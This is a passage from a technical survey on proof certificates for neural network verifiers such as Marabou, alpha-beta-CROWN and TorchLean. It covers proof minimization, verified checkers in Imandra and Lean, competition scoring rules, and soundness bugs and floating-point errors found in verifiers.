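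Marabou's preprocessing stayed on, although proof production does not support it. Marabou preprocesses each query before the search and starts recording the proof only afterwards, so the certificate does not show that preprocessing was correct. If a preprocessing bug made a bound too tight, the network could violate its specification even if the rest of the proof were flawless.

### Removing lemmas that the proof can do without

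Many of the bound lemmas that Marabou stores are useless. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, by largely the same group, describes how to remove them during the search. Each time Marabou closes a leaf, it traces the contradiction back to the lemmas used to derive it. Once it has finished the whole subtree below a node, it deletes the lemmas at that node that no trace has reached, which frees their memory.

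A greedy step then removes some lemmas that the proof does use. The checker's total for a leaf only has to be negative, and it is often far below 0. In the paper's example, the total is −2, and one lemma lowers a variable's upper limit from 1 to 0. The variable's coefficient is 1, so without the lemma the total would be −1. That is still negative, so the lemma isn't necessary for that leaf.

For each Farkas vector, the procedure works like this:

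1. Compute the slack, which is the distance between the total and 0.
2. For each lemma that the vector uses, compute its contribution: the size of the coefficient times the amount by which the lemma tightened the limit.
3. Sort the lemmas from the smallest contribution to the largest.
4. Drop them in this order for as long as the sum of the dropped contributions fits within the slack.

With a slack of 1 and contributions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the algorithm drops the first two lemmas and keeps the last. Starting with the smallest contributions removes as many lemmas as possible from that vector. As printed, the algorithm allows the sum of the dropped contributions to equal the slack. This is harmless when the vector proves a lemma, but at a leaf it would make the total exactly 0, and the checker would reject the proof.

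The best choice for one vector may not be the best for the whole proof. If another part of the proof needs a lemma anyway, dropping it here uses up slack and saves nothing, so the procedure keeps such lemmas. A global variant also changes the order, first trying to drop the lemmas that depend on the most others, because removing one may make a whole chain unnecessary.

### Results on six benchmarks

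The experiments compared Marabou with and without these methods on six sets of queries:

- **ACAS Xu:** the same 180 queries as in 2022.
- **Cersyve:** 12 networks from control systems, with 65 to 198 ReLUs.
- **CORA:** a classifier of handwritten digits with 1,750 ReLUs. The question is whether small changes to an image can change the answer.
- **MaxLeaky:** a small wine classifier that uses other piecewise-linear functions besides ReLU.
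- **Robotics:** controllers with 32 ReLUs that steer a robot around obstacles.
- **SafeNLP:** two text classifiers with 128 ReLUs each.

Every run used a single processor. ACAS Xu and CORA had limits of 5 hours and 16 GB of memory per query, and the others had 2.5 hours and 2 GB. The table compares plain Marabou with the version that uses both dependency analysis and the greedy step. Proof size is the number of vectors, counting leaves and lemmas. Verification times include queries where Marabou found a violation, while the other two columns cover only UNSAT queries.

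| Benchmark | Average proof size (vectors) | Average verification time (s) | Average checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66.4 → 7.8 |
| Cersyve | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 | 13.8 → 2.6 |
| CORA | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 → 34,852 | 60.9 → 59.7 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Robotics | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
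| SafeNLP | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

Dependency analysis accounts for most of the reduction, and on its own brings the average ACAS Xu proof down to 59,231 vectors. The averages show that it reduces proof size by a factor of between 1.3 and 5.1, although the paper's conclusion describes the effect as an order of magnitude on several benchmarks. Checking time on ACAS Xu falls more than proof size does. The paper hypothesizes that this is because the remaining vectors contain more zeros and are quicker to process.

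These averages cover only the queries that every version solved. They leave out the ones on which plain Marabou ran out of memory, and those probably have the largest proofs. The full count for ACAS Xu shows how many there were:

| Version | Violation found | UNSAT | Out of time | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Marabou | 41 | 82 | 0 | 57 |
| Dependency analysis | 44 | 107 | 29 | 0 |
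| With the greedy step | 44 | 104 | 21 | 11 |
| With the global variant | 44 | 96 | 20 | 20 |

Dependency analysis eliminated all 57 memory failures. Of those queries, 25 then returned UNSAT, 3 returned violations, and 29 ran out of time. Adding either minimization step made the average proof smaller, but fewer queries were solved because some runs ran out of memory again. The extra records these methods keep for each lemma may be the cause, as the paper suggests for a similar small loss on MaxLeaky.

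The greedy step did help on the other benchmarks where limits mattered. On CORA, UNSAT answers rose from 107 to 118 with dependency analysis and to 122 with the greedy step. On SafeNLP, the corresponding counts were 196, 214 and 219. On Robotics, every version certified all 214 UNSAT queries.

One ACAS Xu query either failed the check or ran out of memory in every version. This matches the 2022 evaluation, where a single query had many faulty leaves. The paper again attributes the problem to numerical instability.

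### Proofs about neural safety certificates

Cersyve is the benchmark closest to the question of whether a controller keeps a system safe over time. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe Cersyve's networks as "neural safety certificates". The term is confusing here, because such a network is a trained function that marks some states as safe. It needs a proof itself and is not a certificate that a checker could accept.

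The proof must show that, for every state in a bounded region, a state the network marks as safe satisfies the safety constraint and the controller always leads from a marked state to another marked state. These two properties make the marked set an invariant, so a system that starts inside it stays safe for any number of steps, provided the model of the system is accurate. The benchmark builds the model and the controller into the same network, which turns the problem into an ordinary query about one network.

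Six of the 12 queries are UNSAT. Marabou certified five of them, and the sixth exceeded the 2 GB memory limit with every method. For the queries Marabou solved, the greedy step shortened the average proof by about two thirds and reduced the average checking time by about four fifths.

The Cersyve proofs are large for such small networks, averaging 51,284 vectors for at most 198 ReLUs. The CORA proofs average 8,820, but each rules out only one of the nine wrong digits, so a full certificate needs roughly 79,000. That is about one and a half times the Cersyve average, for a network with almost nine times as many ReLUs. The difference in input ranges may explain this, since a Cersyve proof covers a whole region of states and a CORA proof covers only small changes to one image.

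### How compact the certificates are

Compactness depends on the size of the controller. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and biases, from five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. Similar arithmetic gives the other sizes in this table:

| Benchmark | Weights and biases | Vectors in the reduced proof | Vectors per weight or bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 483 | 8,017 | 17 |
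| ACAS Xu | 13,305 | 52,890 | 4.0 |
| SafeNLP | 4,226 | 10,119 | 2.4 |
| CORA, all nine sub-queries | 575,260 | about 79,000 | 0.14 |

Only CORA has fewer vectors than weights, and counting vectors understates the size of the proof because each vector has one entry per equation. An ACAS Xu query has about 605 equations before preprocessing: 305 for the weighted sums and 300 for the extra variables that represent phase splits. If no entry were 0, the reduced proof would contain 32 million numbers, about 2,400 times as many as the network contains. Many entries are probably 0, but the paper reports neither their share nor the size of the files. The ratio for ACAS Xu therefore lies between 4 and 2,400, and the certificate is compact only if the ratio is near the bottom of that range.

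The certificates do better on checking time. On ACAS Xu, checking takes about 8 seconds on average and verification about 295, although the verification average includes queries with a violation. The comparison is cleaner on CORA, where the averages cover only UNSAT queries. Without minimization, checking took longer than verification (1,633 seconds against 1,278). With the greedy step, checking took about a sixth of the verification time.

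All these checking times are for the checker that comes with Marabou. An independently written one could be slower.

Minimization can remove lemmas but not leaves, because every case needs its own contradiction. A proof with 40,000 leaves will therefore still have at least 40,000 vectors. Shrinking it further requires fewer splits, which is the goal of clause learning in *PICID*.

### Certifying a smaller network instead

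Another way to shrink a proof is to prove the property for a smaller network and then show that the result carries over. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes a certificate that combines an ordinary proof tree for the smaller network with a proof that, for every permitted input, the smaller network's possible outputs include the original network's output. If none of those possible outputs violates the specification, the original network's output can't violate it either.

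The smaller network comes from CORA, the verification toolbox the benchmark is named after. CORA merges neurons whose outputs stay within similar bounds, replacing them with a range of possible values. In the paper's example, three neurons have outputs in the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11]. A neuron in the next layer multiplies these outputs by 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to its input. CORA deletes the three neurons and adds this range to that neuron's bias. Marabou can handle the range as a pair of inequalities or as an extra bounded input.

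To check a merge, the checker removes the same rows and columns from the weight matrices and recomputes the range. This part of the certificate needs one step per layer, so it grows with the number of layers, not the number of phase splits. But checking merges adds new rules to the trusted base.

The paper also suggests writing proofs only when they are likely to succeed:

1. Build a small network by merging many neurons.
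2. Verify it with any fast verifier, without recording a proof.
3. If the answer is UNSAT, run a proof-producing verifier on the small network and prove that the merges were sound.
4. If the fast verifier finds a violation, test it on the original network. A real violation ends the search.
5. If the violation occurs only in the small network, or if the proof attempt fails, undo some of the merging and try again.

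The savings are unknown because the paper leaves implementation and evaluation for future work. Merging widens the range of possible outputs, so proving a property that holds by a small margin may require a network almost as large as the original.

### Certificates for bound propagation

Marabou's proofs depend on the simplex algorithm, but the strongest verifiers mostly use bound propagation. When a ReLU could be either active or inactive, they bound its output between straight lines. For example, if its input b lies between −1 and 1, the output is at most 0.5b + 0.5. Passing such lines through the network gives a linear lower bound on the network's output, and the minimum of that bound over a box of inputs is easy to compute. If the minimum is too low to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem and tries again.

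Dividing the permitted inputs into regions suits graphics processors, which can do the same calculation for many regions at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* reports that the verifier can process tens of thousands of regions simultaneously. A certificate would have to justify the result for every region and show that the regions together cover all the permitted inputs.

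Farkas vectors alone cannot do this, because the line 0.5b + 0.5, like a bound lemma, depends on the shape of the ReLU function. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* lists support for such steps as future work and says it will probably be more complex than the current proofs.

*TorchLean* (2026) instead uses the proof assistant Lean to check limits that an external verifier supplies for the values in the network. The checker recomputes the limits and compares the two sets. It accepts a supplied limit that is looser than its own but rejects a tighter one unless it can prove the stronger claim. This works for simple interval limits and for the CROWN family of methods, which includes alpha-beta-CROWN. The checker repeats some of the verifier's arithmetic, so it saves less work than a Farkas vector would, but it doesn't have to rely on the verifier's record of how it found the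 limits. TorchLean can also compute limits entirely within Lean, but only for demonstration-sized networks.

NeuralSAT, which also relies on approximate bounds, can already write proofs for whole searches, though they were slow to check in the *PICID* evaluation.

### The gap in scale

The annual VNN-COMP competition shows what neural network verifiers can do without certificates. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 programs on 30 benchmarks. In the main track, alpha-beta-CROWN correctly answered 3,164 of 3,373 queries, 1,982 of them with UNSAT. Programs earned points for UNSAT answers without having to prove them. The organizers call mandatory UNSAT proofs "a longer term goal".

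The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The overall score of alpha-beta-CROWN implies that it answered some of the VGGNet16 queries, but doesn't show whether any of those answers was UNSAT. The largest network in the minimization experiments was the CORA classifier, which is about 240 times smaller than VGGNet16.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* used every competition benchmark on which proof-producing Marabou scaled reasonably well at the time. There were four: ACAS Xu, Cersyve, SafeNLP and part of CORA. The difference in time limits for these four is also large:

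| Benchmark | Limit per query in VNN-COMP 2026 | Limit per query with proofs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 116 seconds | 5 hours |
| CORA | 30 seconds on average | 5 hours for each of nine sub-queries |
| Cersyve | about 90 seconds on average | 2.5 hours |
| SafeNLP | 20 seconds | 2.5 hours |

These are time limits, not running times. Most competition entries also used a graphics processor, while Marabou ran on a single ordinary processor. Marabou did not take part in the 2026 competition, so the results there don't provide a comparison under equal conditions. The table therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from writing proofs and how much from Marabou's slower search.

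For controllers, the gap depends mainly on their input. The Robotics networks take nine numbers as input, and Marabou certified every safe query about them; verification averaged about half a second. The competition also includes a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Its network, which includes a model that generates the images, has about 203,000 parameters and was not among the four benchmarks with certificates. It has fewer parameters than the CORA classifier, so parameter count alone does not determine which controllers can have a certificate.

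## Checkers that are themselves proved correct

The checking times for Marabou come from a checker in Marabou's own code. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that this checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a fixed number of digits. A rounding error could therefore affect both the proof and the check. The paper recommends writing checkers in a functional programming language, where a programmer can use exact arithmetic and prove that the checker never accepts an invalid certificate.

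### Proof-carrying code

In 1997 George Necula described a way to run a stranger's program safely, which he called proof-carrying code. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The sender attaches a proof that the program complies with it. The receiver then takes three steps:

1. Read the program and calculate from it the formula that must be true if the program complies.
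2. Check that the attached proof proves this formula.
3. Run the program without monitoring it further.

The first step ties the proof to the program. If somebody alters the program in transit, the receiver calculates the formula for the altered version. Either the old proof doesn't prove that formula, or it does and the altered program is safe too. The receiver doesn't have to trust the sender, the sender's compiler or the tool that found the proof.

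The buyer of a learned controller could do the same by building the root constraints from the weights that will run in the car and accepting only a closed proof tree with those constraints at its root. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) applies Necula's idea to programs with neural components, and requires the checker to be simple and to give strong guarantees of its own.

### How SAT solvers did it

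SAT solvers, which decide whether some assignment makes a propositional formula true, already work this way. The solver writes each clause it learns to a file, and a checker confirms that every clause follows from earlier ones. The common DRAT format doesn't record which earlier clauses each new one follows from, so the checker has to search for them, but a later format, LRAT, lists them.

Solvers can keep writing DRAT, because a separate program can convert it to LRAT. Nobody has to trust this converter, since the LRAT check fails if it lists the wrong clauses. This eases the conflict between small certificates and simple checkers, because the hard work of filling in details happens outside the trusted base. Researchers have proved several LRAT checkers correct, and the proof for one of them, cake_lpr, extends to the machine code that the processor runs.

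SMT solvers, which combine propositional logic with theories such as linear arithmetic, also produce proofs. Some proof assistants check these proofs when they use a solver to automate a step. Desmartin and colleagues know of no directly verified SMT solver.

### A checker written in Imandra

Desmartin and colleagues wrote their checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. They therefore prove theorems about the program they run, rather than about a separate mathematical model that could differ from it.

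With each version, the label "certified" covered more of the checker. In 2023, Desmartin and colleagues had a working checker and proofs of some facts from linear algebra. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presented a "certified core", the use of the Farkas lemma. It also reported proofs of some facts about the tree structure, but left full certification open. Only the version published in 2025 has a soundness theorem for the whole tree, including the test for missing branches.

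Imandra calculates with exact numbers of any length, so the checker makes no rounding errors. The checker also uses a different form of the Farkas lemma, stated for linear polynomials instead of a matrix. As in the proofs that *PICID* writes, a certificate has a multiplier for every equation and every limit, so that all the variables cancel and a negative constant remains. This form suits automated proof because a polynomial is a list of coefficients, whereas some earlier formal proofs of the lemma depend on large matrix libraries. With its auxiliary lemmas, the Imandra proof is nearly 200 lines long.

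The Farkas vector may itself contain rounding errors, because the checker only tests whether the vector proves a contradiction. In the toy network's two-leaf tree, the vector (0, 1, 1, 1) closed the branch where the second ReLU is active. Suppose that rounding had changed the third entry to 0.999:

```
1     · E2     −2·f1 − b2
0.999 · E3     0.999·f2 − 0.999·y
1     · E5     b2 − f2
-------------------------------------------
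sum            −2·f1 − 0.001·f2 − 0.999·y
```

To cancel the variables, the checker adds 2 times f1 ≥ 0, 0.001 times f2 ≥ 0 and 0.999 times y − 0.25 ≥ 0. The result is −0.24975, so the imperfect vector is still a valid proof. If rounding had produced 1.001 instead, f2 would have had a positive coefficient. The checker couldn't have cancelled it, because the tree states no upper limit for f2, and would have rejected the leaf. Exact arithmetic prevents false acceptances, but it doesn't correct a vector that rounding has made invalid.

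### What the soundness theorem covers

According to the main theorem, if the checker accepts a proof tree for a query, no assignment of values satisfies all of the query's equations, limits and ReLU constraints.

The checker's soundness proof has the same structure as the one for textbook tableaux, with the Farkas lemma applied at the leaves. The checker can split a problem into the two phases of a ReLU, or into the cases where a variable is at most k and at least k. Desmartin and colleagues prove that the two cases cover every possibility for both kinds of split.

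An error in the paper illustrates why a machine should check such proofs. The printed lemma about ReLU splits sets the upper limit of b to 0 on the active side, which would wrongly exclude every neuron with a positive input. The printed code, which Imandra checked, does not set this limit to 0.

The theorem guarantees only soundness, so a checker that rejected every proof would also satisfy it. Tests have to show that the checker accepts valid proofs.

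The theorem also does not cover Marabou's bound lemmas. Desmartin and colleagues implemented these rules in Imandra but have not proved them sound. They call the lemmas key to verifying larger networks.

The query is another gap, because the checker reads its matrix and limits from the proof file that Marabou writes. Marabou calculates some of the limits by passing the input range forward through the network, and the theorem takes them as given. An error in these limits could do the same damage as a preprocessing bug. Necula's receiver avoids this problem by calculating the formula from the program. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their theorem towards the network and the user's specification.

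### What the verified check costs

The evaluation used two benchmarks, a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide and the robot controllers from the minimization experiments. Desmartin and colleagues switched off Marabou's bound lemmas and kept only proofs smaller than 5 MB, which excluded 17 proofs from the first benchmark and 33 from the second.

| | Collision avoidance | Robotics |
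|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs that Marabou produced | 293 | 213 |
| Proofs under 5 MB | 276 | 180 |
| Of these, accepted by both checkers | 276 | 180 |
| Average solving time, Marabou | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average checking time, Marabou's checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average checking time, Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The Imandra checker accepted all 456 proofs, so it does not routinely reject valid ones. But the evaluation excluded the largest proofs, where slow checking matters most.

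The verified check in Imandra takes on average 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as the original run of Marabou, although a certificate is supposed to take much less time to check than to find. Marabou's own checker meets that standard, and is roughly 8,000 times faster than Imandra on the first benchmark and 900 times faster on the second.

Desmartin and colleagues suggest two causes. Exact fractions take longer to process than rounded numbers, and the checker stores vectors as plain lists, which are easy to reason about but slow. They also suggest that Imandra's time may be proportional to Marabou's solving time, but say this needs further investigation. A fixed overhead for each proof, such as starting the program or reading the file, would explain the averages equally well. Marabou's checker took ten times as long on the second benchmark as on the first, while Imandra's time rose by only 8%.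 Such an overhead would be easier to reduce than the time spent on exact arithmetic.

The 2023 version gives some support for this. Its developers translated the checker into OCaml, a general-purpose language with an optimizing compiler, and ran it on proofs about ACAS Xu. The OCaml checker was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker, a much smaller gap, and took less than 40 minutes on every example.

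Giving up bound lemmas also makes Marabou slower. It solved the robotics queries in about half a second on average in the minimization experiments, which used the lemmas, compared with 5.62 seconds without them. The two studies may have used different computers and versions of Marabou, so the lemmas may explain only part of the difference.

### TorchLean

*TorchLean* addresses a different risk, that the verified network may not be the one that runs. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to a file and give the file to a verifier, and each step can change the function the network computes. *TorchLean* gives the example of a wrong convention for padding an image at its edges. A certificate for the network with the wrong padding can be valid but describe a different function from the one that runs.

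TorchLean therefore represents the network as a graph of elementary operations, defined in the proof assistant Lean. The same graph is used to run the network, calculate limits and state theorems. For a restricted class of programs, the developers have proved that translating a network into this graph preserves its meaning. They leave the proof for arbitrary programs to future work.

TorchLean's main verification result is a Lean-checked proof about interval limits. It shows that, for a supported set of operations, if the inputs lie within their limits, every later value lies within its calculated limits. The proof goes through the graph in order. Each operation has a rule for calculating its output limits, and a sound rule gives correct limits whenever the input limits are correct. A second theorem establishes the same result for the function that TorchLean actually runs.

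For the tighter CROWN methods, the developers have proved only some of the operations sound. A certificate from alpha-beta-CROWN can contain linear bounds, the slopes that the optimizer chose for uncertain ReLUs, and a mark for each ReLU: 1 for active, −1 for inactive and 0 for uncertain. The checker accepts the mark −1 only if the upper limit on the ReLU's input is at most 0, and the mark 1 only if the lower limit is at least 0. It then repeats the calculation for each node.

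TorchLean also describes certificates for verifiers that divide the input range into regions. Such a certificate is a closed tableau that splits on the inputs and has computed bounds, instead of Farkas vectors, at its leaves. Checking time grows in proportion to the number of leaves.

The developers tested 30 queries about networks that classify handwritten digits:

| Method | Where it ran | Queries proved safe | Time |
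|---|---|---|---|
| Interval limits | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with imported slopes | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| Alpha-CROWN | outside Lean, ordinary processor | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| Alpha-CROWN | outside Lean, graphics processor | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

The method with the most complete soundness proof proved nothing here. The external verifier did best, but its GPU results become TorchLean guarantees only after the Lean checker repeats the calculation. *TorchLean* suggests splitting and tighter bounds inside the network as ways to prove more.

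These runs also used ordinary floating-point numbers for speed. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks its proofs, cannot verify those operations, so the results are weaker in this respect than Imandra's. TorchLean also contains an exact model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, but it is slow. In a controller example, searching for counterexamples took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds in Lean with this model.

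The paper lists much unfinished work. The checker's developers haven't rebuilt alpha-beta-CROWN's full optimization and search in Lean, or proved that graphics processors or other hardware calculate as the Lean model does. The checker also doesn't yet cover certificates from several other families of solver.

### Other recent proposals

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a certificate format that any verifier could use, with all numbers written as exact fractions. One checker uses Farkas vectors to confirm contradictions, and another confirms that a new constraint follows from earlier ones. Gokavarapu proves that such a check takes time proportional to the number of non-zero matrix entries and the length of the fractions. Like Imandra, these proposals remove rounding errors, but they rely on mathematical arguments and worked examples,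 which are weaker evidence than a machine-checked proof about the program that runs.

Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of neural networks, passes a property to a network verifier and makes the result available in a proof assistant, where an engineer can use it to reason about the whole system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) leaves importing the verifier's proof to future work. Until that is done, the proof assistant accepts the verifier's answer without checking it, so a bug in the verifier could invalidate the conclusion about the whole system.

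### Proving the verifier instead

If someone proved the verifier itself correct, nobody would need certificates. That one proof would cover every later run, including preprocessing and every method for tightening bounds. Users would save the time needed to check certificates and the memory needed to store them. Plain Marabou ran out of memory storing them on ACAS Xu.

Proving the solver itself correct has worked for SAT. IsaSAT is a solver with modern clause learning that its developers proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle. It is slower than the best unverified solvers, but its answers need no certificate. TorchLean's interval method is a small example of the same approach for neural networks.

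Desmartin and colleagues argue that a mature network verifier is a complex library for several platforms, and that verifying it directly would be "close to infeasible". The fastest verifiers also depend on numerical libraries and graphics processors, which the proof would have to cover too. Their code also keeps changing. If developers added a new rule for choosing which ReLU to split, they would have to repair the verifier's correctness proof, but the certificate checker would need no change because any order of splits is valid.

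Certificates do not fully avoid this problem. When a verifier starts to use a new kind of reasoning, as Marabou did with bound lemmas, the checker needs a new rule and a proof that the rule is sound. The Imandra checker still lacks that proof years after Marabou began to record such lemmas. Certificates do remove the need to verify the search, which is the larger and less stable part of the program.

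One can also prove a verifier's mathematical rules sound without verifying its code. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) aims to automate such proofs. These proofs can detect a wrong formula for a bound, but not an error in the code that implements the formula.

A verified checker is the more practical choice today for controllers small enough to have certificates, since the Imandra checker already handles real proofs. A verified verifier would be more attractive for networks whose proofs are too large to store, if someone could make it fast enough.

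### What remains in the trusted base

Once a checker is proved correct, attention shifts to the programs around it, such as the one that reads the network file. *TorchLean* cites a formally verified converter that imports neural networks into the proof assistant Coq. The last column of the table describes a verified network verifier that nobody has yet built at full scale.

| What must be right | Marabou's own checker | Imandra checker | TorchLean | Verified verifier |
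|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | None involved | Imandra | Lean's kernel | The prover used |
| Checking rules and their code | All of it | Bound lemmas, if used; Imandra has proved the rest | CROWN operations without a soundness proof | Nothing; the proof covers the code |
| Compiler and arithmetic | C++ compiler, floating-point numbers | Imandra's runtime or the OCaml compiler, library for exact numbers | Lean's compiler, floating-point numbers in the benchmark runs | Compiler and arithmetic, unless the proof covers them |
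| Parser for the certificate | Marabou's internal data structures | Reader for the proof file | Reader for the certificate file | None needed |
| Translation of the network file | Marabou, including preprocessing | Marabou, including preprocessing and the limits at the root | Python export program for imported networks | File reader, unless the proof covers it |
| Statement of the property | The user | The user | The user | The user |

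## Errors found in verifiers and gaps that certificates leave

Any part of the trusted base could be wrong. A false UNSAT answer is more dangerous than a false SAT answer because it presents an unsafe controller as safe, and it may go unnoticed until somebody finds a violation. Verifiers' error rates are hard to measure because nobody knows the right answer to most benchmark queries, so two research groups have built queries whose answers they know in advance.

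### Queries with known answers

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) designed nine kinds of classifier whose decision stays the same under every permitted change to a given input. One kind uses pairs of ReLUs that receive s + b and s + c, where s is the same sum for both and b and c are constants with b > c. ReLU never decreases, so ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative. The correct class scores a positive constant plus the average of these differences, and every other class scores 0, so the correct class always wins.

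This can still be hard for a verifier to prove. Suppose s lies between −1 and 1, b is 0.1 and c is −0.1. A method that bounds the two ReLUs separately shows only that the first is at least 0 and the second at most 0.9, so it can't rule out a difference of −0.9.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 queries, all with the correct answer UNSAT:

| Verifier | UNSAT (correct) | SAT (false) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
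|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Eight of the 773 definite answers (about 1%) were wrong. Troxell and colleagues blame many of these errors on numerical tolerance, where a program treats a constraint as satisfied even if it is violated by a tiny amount. Some verifiers gave a false SAT answer when the permitted change was 0.999 times the largest change the network could withstand.

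Some of the "known" answers also depend on numerical software. An optimization solver calculated the largest safe change for 31 of the queries. For another 22, which concern polynomial networks, the researchers searched for a violation from 50 random starting points and kept each query for which they found none. A failed search is good evidence that the network is safe, but it doesn't prove it.

Testing a verifier only on safe queries cannot reveal a false UNSAT answer, because UNSAT is correct for all of them. When Troxell and colleagues also tried changes slightly larger than the network could withstand, they found a bug in a popular open-source verifier, which the paper does not name. If the correct class is 1, the negated specification might be "class 2 wins or class 3 wins". A preliminary routine checked each alternative but appeared to return only the result of the last one. If some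 permitted input made class 2 win and none made class 3 win, the verifier could wrongly answer UNSAT. In a tableau, this would mean closing the second branch and ignoring the first, which is still open. The developers have since fixed the bug.

### Hidden violations

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, tested verifiers on networks with planted violations. For each query, they chose a random input within the permitted range and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin while classifying other nearby inputs correctly. They kept a planted violation only if strong automated attacks could not find it, because many verifiers run such an attack first and would otherwise answer SAT without attempting a proof.

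This gave 206 hidden violations in 26 small networks. Every UNSAT answer to one of these queries is false, and three verifiers gave some:

- Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave 10 false answers when they split on neurons, and 7 and 4 respectively when they split on inputs. All of these concerned networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values with its mean.
- The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false answers, 10 about a network with tanh neurons and 19 about vision transformers.

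PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, but neither supports the vision transformers.

The pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to calculate bounds. It treated each patch as starting exactly where the previous one ends, so it calculated wrong bounds without warning when patches overlapped. The library's developers fixed this after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, an external optimization solver.

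Two verifiers that agree may therefore both be wrong for the same reason. Comparing their answers would not have revealed the pooling bug, because both verifiers used the same faulty code.

### How the competition settles disagreements

VNN-COMP mostly uses queries with no known answer, so its organizers need a rule for cases where one program answers SAT and another UNSAT. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) requires the program that claims a violation to supply the violating input, and the organizers run the network on it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Under the written rules, one valid violation proves any number of UNSAT answers wrong, although Troxell and colleagues describe the procedure as majority voting.

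UNSAT answers count as correct if no program finds a violation. This rule is weak because the verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested failed to find most of the hidden violations.

The 2025 competition also revealed that a violating input may violate the specification on one computer but not on another, because the two round differently. The organizers therefore scored the main track twice. One score counted only exact violations, and the other also accepted inputs that missed a violation by up to a millionth. The table gives the number of wrong results under each rule:

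| Program | Exact violations only | Tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

Each program lost exactly as many credited UNSAT answers as it gained errors. In total, the tolerance turned 433 UNSAT answers from right to wrong. As Ladner and colleagues explain in their report on the 2026 competition, a query that is UNSAT as written may become SAT once its limits are loosened, so two programs that contradict each other could both be right. The 433 answers are therefore not necessarily mistakes by the verifiers.

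Under the 2026 rules, a violating input must now satisfy the input limits exactly. If the reference run also violates the specification exactly, any UNSAT answers to that query are wrong. If the reference run misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the program that found the input still gets its points, but no other program loses any. Eight of the 13 programs had at least one wrong result under these rules. Alpha-beta-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an early prototype, had 955. These figures include SAT answers without a valid violating input, so they do not show how many UNSAT answers were false.

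Requiring proofs of UNSAT would reduce reliance on disagreement. In the meantime, the organizers plan to explore using known answers where they exist, as in a benchmark made from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas.

### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

Rounding can cause an error in the proof by corrupting the verifier's own calculation. Even when the proof is correct, rounding can make the deployed network behave differently from the network that the verifier analysed.

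*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, demonstrated an early attack. Jia and Rinard built a small image classifier that compares a neuron u with the constant 0.0000001. Every ReLU before u is always active, so the network up to that point only multiplies and adds. In exact arithmetic, the input to u is never positive, so u is always 0. The constant is therefore always larger, and the classifier never changes its answer, as the verifier CROWN proved.

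The running network uses rounded numbers. Near 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.0000001 apart, so a few rounding errors in a sum of ordinary size can push u above the constant and change the class. CROWN's proof is correct for exact arithmetic but not for the running program.

Jia and Rinard also attacked MIPVerify, which relies on an optimization solver, with images at the very edge of what it would certify. MIPVerify reported that the network was robust on all 32 original test images and on the 32 edge images derived from them. CROWN, which uses looser bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the originals and none of the edge images. The looser bounds gave CROWN some protection against error on an ordinary network, but not on one built to make it give wrong results.

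An attack by Zombori and colleagues in 2021 exploited rounding inside the solver. A certificate would help against this attack, because a checker with exact arithmetic, like the one in Imandra, does not repeat the solver's rounding errors. Marabou's own checker rejected 77 leaves in which the search had produced faulty vectors.

### Networks that change when deployed

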